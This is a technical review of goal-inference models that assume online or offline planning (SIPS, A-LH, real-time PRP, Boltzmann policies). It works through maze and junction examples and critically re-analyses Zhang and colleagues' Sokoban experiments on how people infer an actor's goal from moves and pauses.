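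The observer also uses the simulations to estimate the likelihood of the pause before the move. The 2024 study assumes that thinking times for a goal follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on the average number of states the simulated actors examined. If the average is 10 states for an easy goal and 40 for a hard one, with a standard deviation of 15 for both, a pause equivalent to 40 states is about seven times as probable under the hard goal. The observer multiplies the likelihood of the move by the likelihood of the pause.

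This requires converting states into seconds. The 2024 study treated a long pause as the average amount of search for the hard goals and a short pause as the average for the easy goals. The 2023 study instead scaled the simulated times so their total matched the total observed time. It scored each pause t as e^(−|t* − t|), where t* is the scaled prediction, so the score fell as the error grew, whether the prediction was too long or too short.

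Both studies assume that a pause reflects the effort of choosing only the next move. Zhang points out that people may reuse earlier thinking, so one long pause can include the planning for several quick moves. The actor in SIPS would show this pattern because it searches at the start of each partial plan and then moves without further thought. SIPS doesn't use timing as evidence, but an observer who added it would expect pauses in different places than an observer who assumed A-LH.

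Simulation also avoids the difficulty offline methods have with unsolvable goals. A simulated actor can start pushing the box towards a target the box can never reach. The observer can count her moves in the same way as for any other goal, so the goal's likelihood need not be zero.

Without a stopping rule, such an actor might search forever, so the 2024 study uses a version of A-LH that records every state its searches encounter. If the latest search found a new state, A-LH resets a counter to zero. Otherwise, it adds the number of states examined in that search to the counter, and it declares the goal unsolvable when the total reaches a set limit. Reaching the limit does not prove that the goal is unsolvable. If the limit is low, an actor who keeps revisiting familiar positions could abandon a goal that she might have reached.

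### Real-time PRP

The 2023 study also offers a simpler way to score moves, real-time PRP, which uses the costs that A-LH estimates at each step:

P(O | G) ∝ Π e^(v(s, G) − v(s, G, a))

For each observed state s and action a, v(s, G) is the estimated cost of reaching goal G from s, and v(s, G, a) is the estimated cost if the actor begins with a. An action that adds nothing to the estimated cost contributes a factor of 1, and one that adds two units contributes e^(−2), or about 0.14.

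If the estimates were exact, this would be an offline score. The remaining cost after one move is the starting cost for the next, so the intermediate terms cancel when the observer multiplies the factors, leaving only the waste over the whole path compared with the cheapest plan from the start. Real-time PRP can differ from that score only where the estimates are wrong or change along the way.

In the corridor example, an observer whose estimate ignores the lock sees four steps east as wasting nothing if the actor wants the meeting room and eight units if she wants the kitchen. This favours the meeting room by about 3,000 to one. On the way back, each step west seems to waste two units if she wants the meeting room and none if she wants the kitchen, so the two goals are level by the time she passes her starting point.

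The early evidence continues to favor the meeting room only if the estimate of its distance improves at the door. A search that reaches the badge finds that the meeting room is really 21 steps away and that the route begins to the west. Walking back then wastes no steps under either goal, so the meeting room still scores higher. An observer who uses real-time PRP therefore has to assume that the actor overlooked the badge at first and noticed it later.

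### An actor who keeps improving a policy

Later models from Zhi-Xuan and collaborators do away with the random budget and the partial plan. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, describe an actor who has a policy and improves it as she goes, using a search of at most B steps around her current state. She then acts with probability

P(a | s) ∝ e^(−β Q̂(s, a))

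where Q̂(s, a) is her current estimate of the cheapest route to the goal that begins with action a. This is the Boltzmann noise from Baker and colleagues' mazes, applied to estimated costs. If B is large enough to make the estimates exact, the two models coincide.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with a similar formula, uses the exact costs of optimal plans but calculates them only for the states that the actors visit. This saves the observer a lot of computation. The actors still choose as if they knew every distance, so the planning assumption is offline.

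The search in these models is deterministic, so each goal gives exactly one policy at each moment. The observer therefore has no hidden plans to sum over and only has to multiply the probabilities of the observed actions for each goal. With three goals, twenty moves and a budget of 100 search steps per move, this takes at most 6,000 search steps, and the posterior is exact. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a robot assistant that observes a person's actions and spoken requests to infer what she wants.

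Sampling becomes useful again when there are too many goals to list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the blocks allow between 145 and 807 English words. The particles now stand for possible words instead of possible plans. If the actor puts I on top of N, the algorithm might propose "pink". If she then puts T on top of P, "pink" loses most of its weight because she would have to undo that move to spell it. The researchers chose a budget of 100 and a new search every two moves, partly because those settings matched people's guesses well.

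In SIPS, the noise is in the search, so a single short search may lead the actor several steps in the wrong direction. The policy model puts the noise in the action instead. Each wrong step is then either a separate slip or the result of a wrong cost estimate, and only a wrong estimate can explain a run of wrong steps towards the same place.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) adds another source of wrong estimates. It uses the same kind of formula, but calculates the costs from the state the actor believes she is in. Even an actor who plans carefully might walk to the locked door because she thinks it is open. An observer who doesn't know what the actor knows would have to consider both a false belief and a short search as explanations.

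### What the actor remembers

All of these actors plan while acting, but they keep different things from one move to the next:

| Actor | When the search ends | What she keeps for the next move |
|---|---|---|
| SIPS actor | A random budget runs out | The rest of her partial plan |
| A-LH, fixed threshold | One move leads by more than the threshold | Nothing |
| A-LH, random stopping | At random, sooner if one move clearly leads | Nothing, or optionally the part of the search tree below her move |
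| A-LH that detects unsolvable goals | At random, as above | A list of states found, used only to decide when to give up |
| Policy-updating actor | A fixed budget runs out | Her cost estimates |

(In all of them, a search also ends if it reaches the goal.)

These differences show up as soon as the actor in the corridor turns away from the door. Suppose she uses A-LH with a fixed threshold and has taken one step back. She starts a new search, and because her estimate again ignores the lock, the door looks one step from the meeting room and the square on her other side looks three steps away. The gap immediately exceeds the threshold, so she stops searching and, with the softmax rule above, has an 88% chance of going straight back to the door. She could go back and forth like this for some time.

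The SIPS actor usually avoids this because she commits to a plan. At the door she draws a new search budget, and about 90% of the time it is large enough to find a plan that reaches the badge. She then walks there without reconsidering. But after a very short search, she might take only a step or two before her plan runs out, and the next search could send her back.

A policy-updating actor learns from the failed attempt, even if she looks only one move ahead. At the door, she finds that she can only continue by going back through a square that seems two steps from the room, so she raises the door's estimated distance from one step to three. After she steps back, both directions look equally long. Each further visit raises the estimates near the door until the way west looks shorter.

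An observer who sees someone keep returning to a locked door could therefore consider this normal or quite unlikely for an actor who wants the meeting room, depending on how much she assumes the actor remembers.

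## When do the two assumptions point to different goals?

The two assumptions lead to different interpretations of a move when errors in the heuristic estimate mislead an actor who stops searching early. Whether this changes the inferred goal also depends on how well the other goals explain the same move.

### A wrong turn at a junction

Suppose an actor turns left at a junction, and an observer is considering two goals, A and B, with equal priors. In this made-up example, the route to A has length 10 by the left road and 6 by the right, because the left road leads into a long detour that the actor can't see from the junction. A heuristic that misses the detour estimates the lengths as 3 and 5, so left looks better. For B, the two roads have the same true length and the same estimated length.

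Both observers below assume Boltzmann noise with β = 1. They differ only in the costs they think the actor goes by.

| Assumption | P(left \| A) | P(left \| B) | P(A \| left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, true costs | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Online, one-step lookahead | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

For the offline observer, left is four units worse than right, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. For the online observer, left looks two units better, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Changing the planning assumption multiplies the odds of A by about 49, enough to reverse the conclusion.

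PRP also gives 0.018, because it uses the cost difference between the same two routes. Strict PRP, the 2009 version with yes-or-no answers, rules out A because no lowest-cost plan for A begins with a left turn.

An online actor might still notice the detour before she turns. Suppose she does so with probability d, and then chooses by the true costs. The likelihood of a left turn under A becomes

P(left | A) = 0.018d + 0.88(1 − d)

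This equals 0.5, the likelihood under B, when d is about 0.44. The observer should favour A if d is below that value and B if it is above. To favour A, the observer must therefore think it somewhat more likely than not that the actor missed the detour, but doesn't have to be sure.

As in the locked-door example, a false belief could produce the same turn. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the actor computes an optimal path on a private map of costs. If her map gave the left road a cost of 3 and the right road a cost of 5, she would turn left with probability 0.88 even if she had planned her whole route in advance.

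### Why deeper search brings agreement

By searching further ahead, the actor replaces guesses with costs it has calculated. The table continues the example. Each step has a cost of one unit, and B's two roads stay equal at every search depth.

| Steps searched ahead | Left road to A | Right road to A | P(left \| A) | P(A \| left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
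| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

At ten steps, the search has reached A by both roads. The calculation no longer relies on estimates, so the online and offline likelihoods are equal. However, searching further does not always bring the two likelihoods closer. At two steps, the actor has corrected her estimate for the right-hand road but not for the left-hand one, so the wrong turn looks even better to her.

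As the planning budget grows, the type of noise determines which offline model the online model approaches. The actor in the table can still slip when she chooses a move, so the likelihood of a left turn under A settles at 0.018. The SIPS actor follows her plan without slips, so the same turn becomes almost impossible with a large enough budget, much as in strict PRP.

Some online planners never search that far, however much time they have. At the junction, A-LH with a fixed threshold stops searching at once because the estimates for the two roads already differ by more than one unit. It then most likely turns left.

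### Where the assumptions agree and where they can diverge

We can classify other kinds of behaviour in the same way. The entries for the online planner apply when its search is short and its estimate doesn't account for the relevant obstacle.

| Behaviour | Strict PRP | Offline policy with action noise | Online planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient path in a simple layout | Keeps the goals that the path suits | Favours those goals | Favours those goals |
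| Tempting wrong turn | Rules out the goal that seemed closer | Makes that goal unlikely | Can favour that goal |
| Turning back | Rules out every goal for which the trip was a waste | Treats the wasted steps as separate slips | Favours a goal that explains both the trip and the return |
| Irreversible error | Rules out the lost goal | Gives the lost goal little or no probability | Can favour the lost goal |
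| Goal that is impossible, but not obviously | Rules it out from the start | Has no well-defined likelihood for it | Treats it like a possible goal until the actor would find out |
| Pause midway | Ignores it | Finds it about equally likely under every goal | Can favour the goal that makes the next move hard to choose |

On an open floor, the Manhattan distance is the true distance for an actor who moves along rows and columns, so looking one step ahead is as good as planning the whole route. The estimates don't have to be accurate, because Boltzmann noise depends only on the difference between the estimates for each move. If the estimates at the junction had been 7 and 3 instead of 10 and 6, both would have been too low by three, and the likelihood of turning left would still have been 0.018.

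An online actor is prone to wrong turns when the best route begins by moving away from the goal. In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues call a Sokoban goal "counter-intuitive" if the first push on an optimal path does not bring the box closer to it. An offline actor makes that push as readily as any other, but an actor who searches briefly and relies on the distance to the goal tends to push the box toward the goal instead.

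The difficulty of search can also change which goal an actor pursues, even when the actor wastes no steps. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an actor in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is equally long but harder to work out, she goes to the blue star. No fixed pair of rewards would make an optimal planner behave this way. Boltzmann noise doesn't explain the switch either, because it depends on how good a move is, not on how hard its value is to work out.

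#### Turning back

A short detour is weak evidence about how someone plans. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, the step may have been a slip. If she gets as far as the bus stop, a bad plan is more likely. As in the corridor, a Boltzmann actor would have to make a separate slip at every wrong step, while an online actor could take them all after one short search.

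Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the predictions of SIPS, a Boltzmann policy and a version of PRP on paths of this kind. Their PRP gives each goal the weight e^(−β × wasted steps), with β = 1. In their maze game, the actor wants one of three gems, and each key can open only one locked door. On one path, the actor walks past a second key, opens a door, and later goes back for the key because the blue gem is behind another door. SIPS gives the yellow gem the highest probability at first and switches to blue when the actor turns back. The Boltzmann policy's prediction shifts more gradually, and PRP still gives yellow a high probability for many steps after the turn.

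PRP is slow to favor the blue gem because it keeps counting the wasted trip as evidence against it. Suppose the trip wasted ten steps for blue and none for yellow. Each step back adds two wasted steps for yellow and none for blue, so the actor has to retrace five steps before the waste is equal for both. SIPS can explain the trip and the return together, as a short search followed by a better one.

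This explanation works only if something in the layout could have misled the actor. Masters and Sardina describe an agent who zigzags across an open grid. With β = 1, PRP gives the first goal a probability of 0.97, then the third goal 0.98, and later the first goal more than 0.99. Assuming an online planner doesn't explain this path any better, because even a very short search on an open grid shows the right direction. The observer would do better to suspect a change of goal, a different map or an attempt to deceive.

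#### Mistakes that the actor cannot undo

In another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, the actor ignores two keys that she needs and uses her only key on the first door in front of the blue gem, which leaves her unable to reach any gem. SIPS already favours blue when she turns towards the door and still does after she is stuck, because its heuristic estimate ignores doors, so a short search for the blue gem tends to lead there. PRP doesn't raise the probability of blue when she turns, and once she is stuck it goes back to giving every gem equal probability, including a red one it had eliminated. On a second path, where she can still reach the yellow gem after the mistake, PRP infers that she wants yellow.

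The Boltzmann policy favours the red gem on both paths partly because it plans offline and partly because it discounts future rewards. Discounting makes a goal that takes longer to reach matter less to each choice. With the researchers' settings, and ignoring other moves, a step towards a gem five steps away is about 1.9 times as likely as a step away from it. For a gem 25 steps away, the ratio is 1.08. Ordinary efficient steps can therefore raise the probability of nearby gems. An undiscounted policy, like the one in Baker and colleagues' mazes, would not have this bias, so the comparison on these paths exaggerates how badly offline planning performs.

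#### Impossible goals

Suppose a wall out of sight of the junction cuts A off completely. The estimates are still 3 and 5, so the online observer still gives A a probability of 0.64 after a left turn. Strict PRP excludes A before the actor moves. Both roads to A have infinite cost, so an offline policy with action noise gives no answer unless the modeller adds a rule.

The online likelihood depends on how long the actor takes to discover the obstacle. If A were a marked square in Sokoban and the box were already stuck in a corner, a very short search would show that the goal was impossible, and an online actor would have no reason to keep pursuing it. An observer can also expect actors to choose possible goals. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this expectation belongs in the prior, since whether a goal is possible doesn't depend on the actor's behaviour. An observer can therefore assume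 online planning and still give possible goals a higher prior probability.

#### Pauses

A long wait at the start could mean that an offline actor has a difficult goal, but only an online actor has a reason to stop and think midway.

In a Sokoban example from Zhang and colleagues, the worker has walked up beside the box. One push to the left would put the box on the first target. To get it to the second, the worker must push it away and later bring it back. The walk suits both goals, so an observer who assumes offline planning and uses only actions can't tell which one the worker is pursuing, but a long pause before the next move suggests the second target. In a navigation example from the same study, the path fits an optimal route to only one of two goals, but a long pause points to the other.

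Timing can also strengthen the evidence from a wrong turn. With random stopping, A-LH has an even chance of ending its search at the junction after about 7 states if the actor wants A, and after about 36 if she wants B, as long as the estimates don't change. The search for A is shorter because left looks clearly better, whereas the two roads look the same for B. A quick left turn is therefore stronger evidence for A than the turn alone, while a long hesitation favours B.

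### Online observers can disagree with each other

Assuming that an actor plans online doesn't determine which goal an observer will infer. In the junction example, two observers could both assume that the actor notices the detour if she examines at least 20 states, and that her budget follows the same distribution as in SIPS, with r = 2. The first assumes an average budget of 38 states, so he expects her to notice the detour 72% of the time and gives A a probability of 0.34 after a left turn. The second assumes an average of 8, so he expects her to notice it only 6% of the time and gives A a probability of 0.62. Both observers assume online planning and use the same heuristic, but they favour different goals.

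A better heuristic has much the same effect as a larger budget. If the actor estimated 9 for the left road and 6 for the right, one-step lookahead would give a left turn a likelihood of 0.05 under A. The posterior for A would be 0.09, close to the offline answer.

Researchers vary these settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the Manhattan distance for three of the four paths in their detailed comparison. For the other path, where the actor gets stuck with no gem in reach, they used the distance through the maze with the doors removed. Only doors can mislead an actor who uses this estimate, whereas walls can also mislead one who uses the Manhattan distance.

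Alanqary and colleagues chose the settings that best matched human judgements. For search noise, the best value was 0.5 in the gem game and 0.02 in a game about spelling words with blocks. At 0.5, a state that looks one unit worse than another is about seven times less likely to come next in the search, while at 0.02 the actor almost never chooses it.

Action noise cannot make up for a wrong assumption about search depth. Jacob and colleagues simulated actors who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The actors valued the exits identically and used the same heuristic, but took different routes. A Boltzmann model fitted to their moves inferred no significant difference in noise between the actors, whereas a model with a variable search depth recovered the five depths almost perfectly. That model was given the right heuristic, which an observer of real people would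 have to guess. If an online model matches human judgements better than an offline one, its heuristic may therefore explain part of the difference.

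## Which assumption better predicts human judgements in Sokoban?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked 50 people to watch a Sokoban worker make three moves and then say which of two marked squares, one easy to reach and one hard, the worker was aiming for. The researchers made 13 pairs of animations. The worker waited half a second before the third move in one animation of each pair and three seconds in the other, and the two were otherwise identical. The first two moves were forced and took a tenth of a second each, so they gave no information about the goal.

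People chose the easy square more often after the short wait than after the long one, and the difference across the 13 pairs was statistically significant (t(12) = 4.26, p = 0.001).

The experiment shows that people treat a pause as a sign of mental effort, but not how far ahead they think the actor is looking. The pause at the third move gives some support to online planning, because an actor who had finished planning before she set off would have no reason to stop there. But an actor could also make the forced moves without thinking, stop at the first real choice, and work out the whole route there. She would technically be planning online, because she moved before she had a complete path, but her search would be as thorough as an offline planner's. The researchers also defined a hard goal as one for which A\* examines many states, and A\* searches until it has a complete path. So an observer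 who expects a complete search at the third move would also expect longer waits for harder goals.

People's judgements also differed from the predictions of the researchers' own model after long waits. That model combined real-time PRP with thinking times from A-LH, the planner that searches until one move stands out. After a three-second wait, the model usually picked the hard square, while people still picked the easy one more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats a long wait for an easy goal as more abnormal than people do. Their next experiment points to another possible reason, that people favour easy goals before they see any movement.

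### The 2024 experiment

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept 95. They dropped five whose times or step counts were far from the average on more than three puzzles. Everyone began by playing 23 Sokoban puzzles, nine of them impossible, and could press a button at any point to declare a puzzle unsolvable. They then watched someone else play on the same maps and inferred that player's goal. These trials came in random order and were of three kinds:

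- 20 prior trials, which showed the map and two possible goals but no movement
- 40 observation trials, which showed three moves on the same maps with the same goals
- 9 filler trials, in which the player pressed the button to give up

The researchers did not analyse the fillers. They included them to remind people that a goal might be unsolvable.

The observation trials formed 20 pairs. As in 2023, the first two moves were forced, and only the third move or the pause before it differed within a pair. On *action maps*, the third move led towards a different goal in each trial. *Easy-goal maps* had one easy goal and one that was hard or impossible. The third move was the same in both trials but came after a short pause in one and a long pause in the other. *Competing-path maps* also varied only the pause. One goal had a single good route and the other had two, so a long pause might mean that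 the worker was choosing between them.

Participants answered on a six-point scale from "very confident A" to "very confident B", with no neutral point. The researchers converted these answers to probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for goal A. Averaging these probabilities can hide disagreement. For example, three people who are very confident of A and two who are slightly confident of B average 0.76.

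### What people expected before any movement

In prior trials where only one goal was solvable, participants chose that goal 61% of the time, and their average confidence in it was 0.59. On action maps, where the goals differed mainly in whether they were solvable, the preference was weak, with an average of 0.56 and most people only slightly confident. On easy-goal maps the preference was stronger, but solvability doesn't seem to have been the cause, because people leaned towards the easy goal just as much when the hard one was solvable.

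Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed an *easiness prior*, which gives more probability to goals with shorter solutions. The difficulty of a goal is

s = 5 + length of the shortest solution

and the prior probability of goal A against goal B is

P(A) = s_B / (s_A + s_B)

If A takes 3 steps and B takes 20, their difficulties are 8 and 25, and A's prior is 25/33, or 0.76. The constant 5 added to each step count represents the basic effort of taking in the map. Without it, A's prior would be 0.87.

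An unsolvable goal has no shortest solution, so the researchers gave it a length of 26, the same as the hardest solvable goal in the experiment. An unsolvable goal paired with a solvable goal 15 steps away gets a prior of 20/51, or 0.39. The formula treats an unsolvable goal like a solvable one 26 steps away and has no separate term favouring solvable goals.

Across the 20 maps, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's average answers. That is a close fit for such a simple rule, but the researchers devised the rule after seeing that people preferred easy goals. In their preregistered plan, which Zhang reprints in the thesis, they mention only a prior weighted by solvability. The participants had also just played these maps, so they may have remembered which goals took longest. People who had never tried the puzzles might find it harder to tell an easy goal from a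 hard one.

The preference for easy goals could explain why people and the model disagreed in 2023. On the easy-goal maps, average confidence in the easy goal was 0.69 before any movement, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. A long pause would have to favour the hard goal by more than 2.2 to 1 before an observer judged that goal more likely. The 2023 model gave both goals the same prior, so a pause that favoured the hard goal by any amount would be enough for the model to rate it more likely.

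### How moves and pauses changed people's answers

The table gives average confidence in one of the two goals before and after the observations. The action-map figures are for maps with one solvable goal.

| Map type | Confidence in | Before any move | After one version | After the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The solvable goal | 0.56 | 0.81 (move towards it) | 0.24 (move towards the unsolvable goal) |
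| Easy-goal | The easy goal | 0.69 | 0.86 (short pause) | 0.75 (long pause) |
| Competing-path | The goal with one good route | 0.50 | 0.58 (short pause) | 0.56 (long pause) |

Converting these averages to odds makes the effects easier to compare. On action maps, changing the direction of one move shifted the odds by a factor of about 13. Changing the length of the pause shifted them by a factor of 2 on easy-goal maps and by a factor of less than 1.1 on competing-path maps.

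Solvability made little difference once people had seen an informative move. A move towards the unsolvable goal multiplied the odds of that goal by about 4, and a move towards the solvable goal multiplied its odds by about 3.4. In the researchers' statistical analysis of the action maps, adding the move's direction greatly improved the fit, while adding the goals' solvability made it slightly worse after the usual penalty for extra terms.

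On easy-goal maps, people became more confident of the easy goal even after a long pause, which the researchers had expected to count against it. The third move itself may have raised their confidence. If the short and long pauses were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the move would have roughly doubled the odds of the easy goal. The researchers had chosen a move that lies on a good route to both goals, so an observer who only checks for wasted steps would learn nothing from it. But an observer who expects a short search, or one who merely notices that the box has moved nearer the easy goal, could find the move more typical of someone who wants that goal.

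The pauses on competing-path maps had almost no effect on participants' judgements, perhaps because they are a poor clue. When participants played these maps themselves, they spent less than a second longer thinking when the goal had two routes. Their judgements depended more on whether that goal was solvable.

### Comparing fifteen models

Zhang and colleagues combined three priors with five likelihoods and compared the resulting models with people's answers. One prior was uniform, one was the easiness prior, and one came from data on how the participants solved the puzzles. The likelihoods were:

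- an offline likelihood based on PRP
- an online likelihood from simulations of A-LH, using both the third move and the pause before it
- the same online likelihood using the move alone
- an empirical likelihood based on what the participants had done when they played the maps themselves, again using both move and pause
- the same empirical likelihood using the move alone

The empirical likelihood is the share of participants who made a given move when playing for a given goal, so it involves no planner. If 90% of the participants pushed the box left when playing for goal A, a push to the left has a likelihood of 0.9 under A.

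The researchers measured fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to people's answers. The unit is the *nat*, and a lead of one nat means that the answers are about 2.7 times as probable under the better model. The thesis prints each model's gain over the combination of uniform prior and offline likelihood:

| Likelihood | Uniform prior | Easiness prior | Prior from puzzle data |
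|---|---|---|---|
| Offline (PRP) | 0 | 52 | 54 |
| Online, move and pause | 1,443 | 1,556 | 1,551 |
| Online, move only | 1,479 | 1,586 | 1,582 |
| Empirical, move and pause | 1,516 | 1,501 | 1,504 |
| Empirical, move only | 1,407 | 1,514 | 1,505 |

The best model combines the easiness prior with the online likelihood and leaves out pauses. Changing the prior matters much less than changing the likelihood. With a uniform prior, replacing the offline likelihood with the online one improves the fit by 1,479 nats, or 0.39 nats for each of the 3,800 answers (95 people with 40 trials each). This makes a typical answer about one and a half times as probable.

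Including pauses did not improve the fit overall, and it worsened the online models' fit by 30 to 36 nats. Pauses improved the fit on the easy-goal maps, where people did respond to them, but worsened it on the other two types. Only the empirical likelihood with a uniform prior gained from pauses, rising from 1,407 to 1,516, and that gain disappeared with the easiness prior. One possible reason is that short pauses and short solutions both point to the easy goal, so a quick move adds less information to a model that already favours easy goals.

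### Did people assume an online planner?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants "implicitly assumed" an actor who plans online, because the offline likelihood fits poorly. But the two likelihoods differ in more than the planning assumption, and the trials with unsolvable goals greatly affect the comparison.

PRP finds no plan for an unsolvable goal, so the offline model always ranked a solvable goal above an unsolvable one, whatever the worker did. The researchers added 0.025 to the value for each goal so that no probability would be zero. If the original values were 0 and 1, the unsolvable goal gets a probability of 0.025/1.05, or about 0.024. People gave the unsolvable goal a probability of 0.76 after the worker moved towards it.

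The log-likelihood punishes this kind of error heavily. Suppose an observer's answer gives a goal probability r and a model gives it p. One way to score the answer is

loss = −r × ln(p) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

With r = 0.76 and p = 0.024, the offline model's loss is about 2.8 nats per answer. This is far worse than a coin flip, which always gives 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. The coin flip is nearly as good here as a perfect prediction of 0.76, which would have a loss of 0.55.

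With 95 observers, each trial of this kind lowers the offline model's log-likelihood by about 205 nats relative to a coin flip. The total depends on the number of such trials. The published statistics imply about 16 trials on action maps and 8 on easy-goal maps, because the reported measure of fit penalises each extra term by the logarithm of the number of answers, and a reader can work backwards to that number. Sixteen action trials would fit two layouts, each shown with both goals solvable, only the first, only the second, or neither. Four of those trials would then show a move towards the only unsolvable goal, and together they would lower the offline model's log-likelihood by about 820 nats relative to a coin flip, more than half of its 1,479-nat deficit.

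The total scores suggest much the same. Suppose the remaining 16 trials were on competing-path maps. A model that exactly matched people's average answer for every row and version in the table of moves and pauses would then beat a coin flip by about 265 nats on action maps, 160 on easy-goal maps and 15 on competing-path maps, or 440 in all. The best model in the experiment beat the offline model by 1,586 nats, so a coin flip would have beaten the offline model by roughly 1,100. This estimate is rough because a model that also captured differences between individual maps could beat a coin flip by somewhat more than 440 nats. Still, any model that avoided being confidently wrong about unsolvable goals would have achieved most of the online model's lead over the offline model.

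The amount added to avoid zeros also affects the result. If the researchers had added 0.1 instead of 0.025, the offline model would have given the unsolvable goal a probability of 0.083 and would have lost about 360 nats less on the same four trials. The offline planning assumption doesn't determine which amount is right. The researchers treated unsolvable goals as 26 steps long in the easiness prior, but made no similar allowance in the offline likelihood.

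The preregistered analysis, a regression between each model's probabilities and people's ratings, would have been less sensitive to such errors. A regression can shrink a model's extreme predictions towards the middle before measuring their fit, whereas the log-likelihood uses them unadjusted.

#### What observers knew about the goals

People's answers on the action maps conflict with what one kind of offline observer should conclude. An observer who knows that a goal is unreachable, and believes that the worker planned the whole route correctly before moving, should not think that the worker is heading there. A worker who had planned correctly would have pressed the button.

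But the observers may not have noticed that the goal was unreachable. Although they had played the same maps, in the prior trials on action maps they favoured the solvable goal by only 0.56 to 0.44. Suppose that only one observer in eight realises which goal is unsolvable, and that all of them assume the worker has a complete plan. Before any move, the one who knows is certain of the solvable goal and the other seven are undecided, so the average for the solvable goal is 0.56, as in the experiment. If the worker then moves towards the unsolvable goal, and the seven give that goal 0.85 while the one who knows gives it 0.02, the average is 0.75, close to the observed 0.76. After a move towards the solvable goal, the same group would give that goal an average of 0.87, a little above the observed 0.81.

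This invented group shows that the answers can be explained without assuming online planning. An observer could also know that the goal is unsolvable but think that the worker has misread the map and may have a complete plan that won't work. The filler trials, in which workers gave up, made it natural to expect that some workers were attempting unsolvable goals.

#### Maps designed to make offline planning uninformative

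The easy-goal and competing-path maps were designed so that only pauses could distinguish the goals, and the offline likelihood was the same for both goals in every trial on them. With a uniform prior, the offline model therefore gave each goal a probability of 0.5 on 24 of the 40 trials, by the count above.

This indifference comes from how the researchers scored plans, and other offline models would not produce it. Zhang and colleagues (2023) define PRP's score by comparing the shortest plan overall with the shortest plan that contains the observed moves. On a competing-path map, the third move adds no steps to the shortest plan for either goal, so both goals get the same score. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula also counts the extra steps needed to avoid the observed moves. If avoiding the third move adds two steps for the goal with one good route and none for the other, the likelihoods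 with β = 1 are 0.88 and 0.5, and the first goal has a posterior of 0.64.

An offline policy with action noise gives a similar answer. An actor who wants the goal with two equally good routes makes the observed move about half the time, while one who wants the other goal nearly always makes it, so the posterior for the goal with one good route is close to 0.67. People's confidence in that goal rose from 0.50 to 0.58 after a short pause and to 0.56 after a long one. The second rise surprised the researchers, who had expected a long pause to favour the other goal. Both offline models predict a rise from the move alone, though they overestimate its size. The online simulations can also use this evidence because they count how often each move occurs. The online model's advantage on these maps may therefore come from using move probabilities, which an offline policy also has.

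The offline model also lacked a term for pauses, but this probably made little difference to the result because the best online model did not use pauses either.

#### Noise, memory and a single choice

A-LH had an advantage in handling uncertainty because its softmax rule allows for errors. When its simulated actors had the goals from the action maps, they made the expected move 82% of the time, which is close to the confidence people expressed after seeing such a move. An offline planner with similar noise might have matched people's answers equally well whenever both goals were solvable. Zhang and colleagues did not include one among the fifteen models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a limited search from the effect of well-chosen noise.

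The best empirical model raises a similar difficulty, because it gained 1,516 nats without any assumption about planning, against 1,586 for the best online model. An observer could therefore get most of the improvement just by knowing how often people make each move on these maps. A-LH derives this information by simulation, but the observers could have drawn on memory, since they had just played the same maps with the same goals. A person who remembers pushing the box left for goal A doesn't have to imagine anyone's search. Zhang acknowledges in the thesis that observers may rely on general ideas about behaviour instead of simulating the actor's planning.

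The models also had to explain only one choice per trial, the third move. To infer the goal from a single move, an observer needs the probability of that move under each goal. A short search, a noisy complete plan and a memory of one's own play can all produce the same probabilities for the two goals. Their predictions would differ more over a longer sequence, in which a worker might follow a bad partial plan for several steps, stop, and turn back.

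The results are good evidence that observers don't use PRP as the researchers implemented it, and that A-LH can predict people's answers without data on how people play. They are much weaker evidence about whether observers think the worker looked only a few moves ahead.

### A fairer test

To test the planning assumption alone, researchers could use a single planner and vary only how far it searches, from a move or two before relying on its heuristic to a complete path. The heuristic, the rule for choosing a move, and the treatment of pauses would stay the same. For each search depth, the researchers could set the noise using half of the participants and test the predictions on the other half. If a limited search still predicted people's answers better than a complete one, differences in noise or in the heuristic could not explain the result.

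The main comparison should use only solvable goals, so that the results don't depend on how a modeller treats infinite costs, and maps on which the two versions favour different goals. Sokoban's counter-intuitive goals are suitable. Suppose that pushing the box left brings it closer to goal A but leads to a longer solution, with the same costs and estimates as the wrong turn at the junction. After that push, an observer who assumes a complete plan would give A a probability of 0.03, while one who assumes a one-step search would give it 0.64. Even a fairly noisy average of human judgements could distinguish these predictions.

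Maps with unsolvable goals would still be useful in a separate comparison. The researchers could tell half of the observers which goals are unreachable and leave the others to work it out. If observers who know that a goal is unreachable still infer it when the worker moves towards it, ignorance of the map can't explain their answers. They might think that the worker has misread the map, so the instructions would also have to say that the worker sees it correctly.

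The most direct test would be to tell one group of observers that the worker had to decide on a complete route before touching the box, tell another that the worker chose each move along the way, and show both groups the same recording. In the example above, after the push to the left, the first group should judge goal A less likely and the second should judge it more likely. If the two groups gave the same answers, people would not be using the planning assumption in this task, however well an online model fit their judgements. A third group, given no description, would show what people assume by default.

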